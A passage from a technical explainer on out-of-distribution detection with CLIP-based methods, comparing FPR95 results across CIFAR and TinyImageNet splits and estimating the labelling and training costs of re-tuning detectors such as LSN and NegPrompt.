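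Zhu and colleagues did not tune the detectors on the new datasets, so their results don't show how much re-tuning would have helped. Two older papers allow a rough comparison, because both divide CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into known and unknown classes as ZOC does. In 2023, Wang and colleagues applied CLIPN without training it on any CIFAR images. In 2024, Nie and colleagues trained CoOp and LSN on 128 labelled images of each known class. The table gives FPR95, averaged over five splits.

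| Known classes | MCM, no training | CLIPN, reused | CoOp, re-tuned | LSN with CoOp, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of CIFAR-10's 10 | 51.87% | 53.21% | 35.21% | 25.16% |
| 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 | 79.18% | 65.98% | 72.24% | 53.28% |

Re-tuned LSN accepted fewer than half as many OOD images as CLIPN on CIFAR-10, and its acceptance rate was 13 percentage points lower on CIFAR-100. The comparison between CLIPN and MCM is less certain because the groups used different CLIP weights. In 2023, Wang and colleagues also tested the largest softmax value as a score with their own weights, and got 68.68% on CIFAR-10 and 84.29% on CIFAR-100. CLIPN's single training run improved on this baseline on both datasets, but the baseline is weak because it doesn't use MCM's higher temperature.

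LSN's gains were even larger when the known and unknown classes had less in common. In 2024 tests with four vehicle classes from CIFAR-10 as ID and ten animal classes from CIFAR-100 as OOD, FPR95 was 46.68% for MCM, 14.26% for CoOp and 6.27% for LSN with CoOp. On 20 classes of TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures, FPR95 was 74.36% for MCM and 53.27% for LSN with CoOp.

These lists are short, so few images need labels, 512 for the four kinds of vehicle and 2,560 for 20 classes. However, Nie and colleagues did not test NegLabel on these splits, and that method might have achieved part of the gain without labels.

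### What twenty datasets would cost

Suppose a user has twenty datasets with 100 classes each. The table gives the number of labelled training images for each method, based on the numbers per class in the original papers.

| Method | Labelled training images | Training runs by the user |
|---|---|---|
| MCM or NegLabel | 0 | 0 |
| CLIPN, using the released model | 0 | 0 |
| KR-NFT, tuned once on ImageNet | 4,000 | 1 |
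| NegPrompt, trained on a tenth of each list | 3,200 | 20 |
| ID-like, with 4 images per class | 8,000 | 20 |
| NegPrompt, trained on every class | 32,000 | 20 |
| LSN | 256,000 | 20 |

If labelling an image takes ten seconds, labelling would take about 711 hours for LSN, 89 for NegPrompt and 22 for ID-like. KR-NFT's 4,000 images come from ImageNet and already have labels. Setting a threshold from 100 ID images per dataset would add 2,000 images for any method that doesn't use CLIPN's built-in cutoffs, but these are quicker to check because they don't need class labels.

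The papers report training times only for ImageNet-1K.

| Method | One run on ImageNet-1K | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|
| KR-NFT | 0.25 hours | 5 hours |
| ID-like | 3.3 hours | 66 hours |
| NegPrompt | 7.4 hours | 148 hours |

These times come from different groups and settings. Zhu and colleagues measured the first two in 2025 on an RTX 3090 graphics card. ID-like's 3.3 hours may be for one image per class, because the FPR95 listed beside it, 31.78%, is the average of ID-like's 2023 results with one image. If so, training with four images per class would take about four times as long. NegPrompt's time is the 443 minutes Li and colleagues reported in 2024.

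Nie and colleagues do not report how many hours LSN takes to train, but they suggest doubling CoOp's time. Using CoOp's 2024 time of 341 minutes per run, that gives 227 hours for twenty runs, which is probably an underestimate for lists of a thousand classes.

A dataset with 100 classes has a tenth as many classes as ImageNet, so it needs a tenth as many images, and each update encodes a tenth as many texts. If the number of passes stays the same, NegPrompt should take between a hundredth and a tenth of its ImageNet time, or 4 to 44 minutes per dataset. Labelling all twenty datasets would take 89 hours, much longer than the 1.5 to 15 hours of computing.

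### When re-tuning is worth it

Re-tuning is most likely to help when untrained scores do badly and the user can label more than a few images per class. MCM, an untrained score, was already almost perfect on car models in 2022. In 2024, NegPrompt and LSN both did worse than MCM on ImageNet when trained on one image per class.

The evidence is inconsistent on whether re-tuning helps with specialised images, even though CLIP has probably seen fewer of them. In the 2025 tests by Noda and colleagues, NegPrompt did far worse than untrained MCM on wildlife photographs, even after training on them, and only slightly better on satellite images. The method also matters, since FA's error rate on the EuroSAT satellite images was about half of LoCoOp's.

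For medical images, another option is to change the underlying model, since a better image encoder for medical scans could help where prompts can't. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested existing detection methods on both general and specialised medical models. They report that their own hierarchical prompt method significantly improved detection.

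Before labelling a whole dataset, a user can check whether re-tuning would help. With 100 classes, the user could treat 20 as unknown, train on a few images of each of the other 80, and compare the tuned detector with MCM and NegLabel on the same split. This check needs no outside OOD images, and it tests the detector on unknown classes that resemble the known ones, where training has helped most on ImageNet. It would also have revealed the problem with the wildlife photographs, if the held-out species were as hard to recognise as those in the benchmark.
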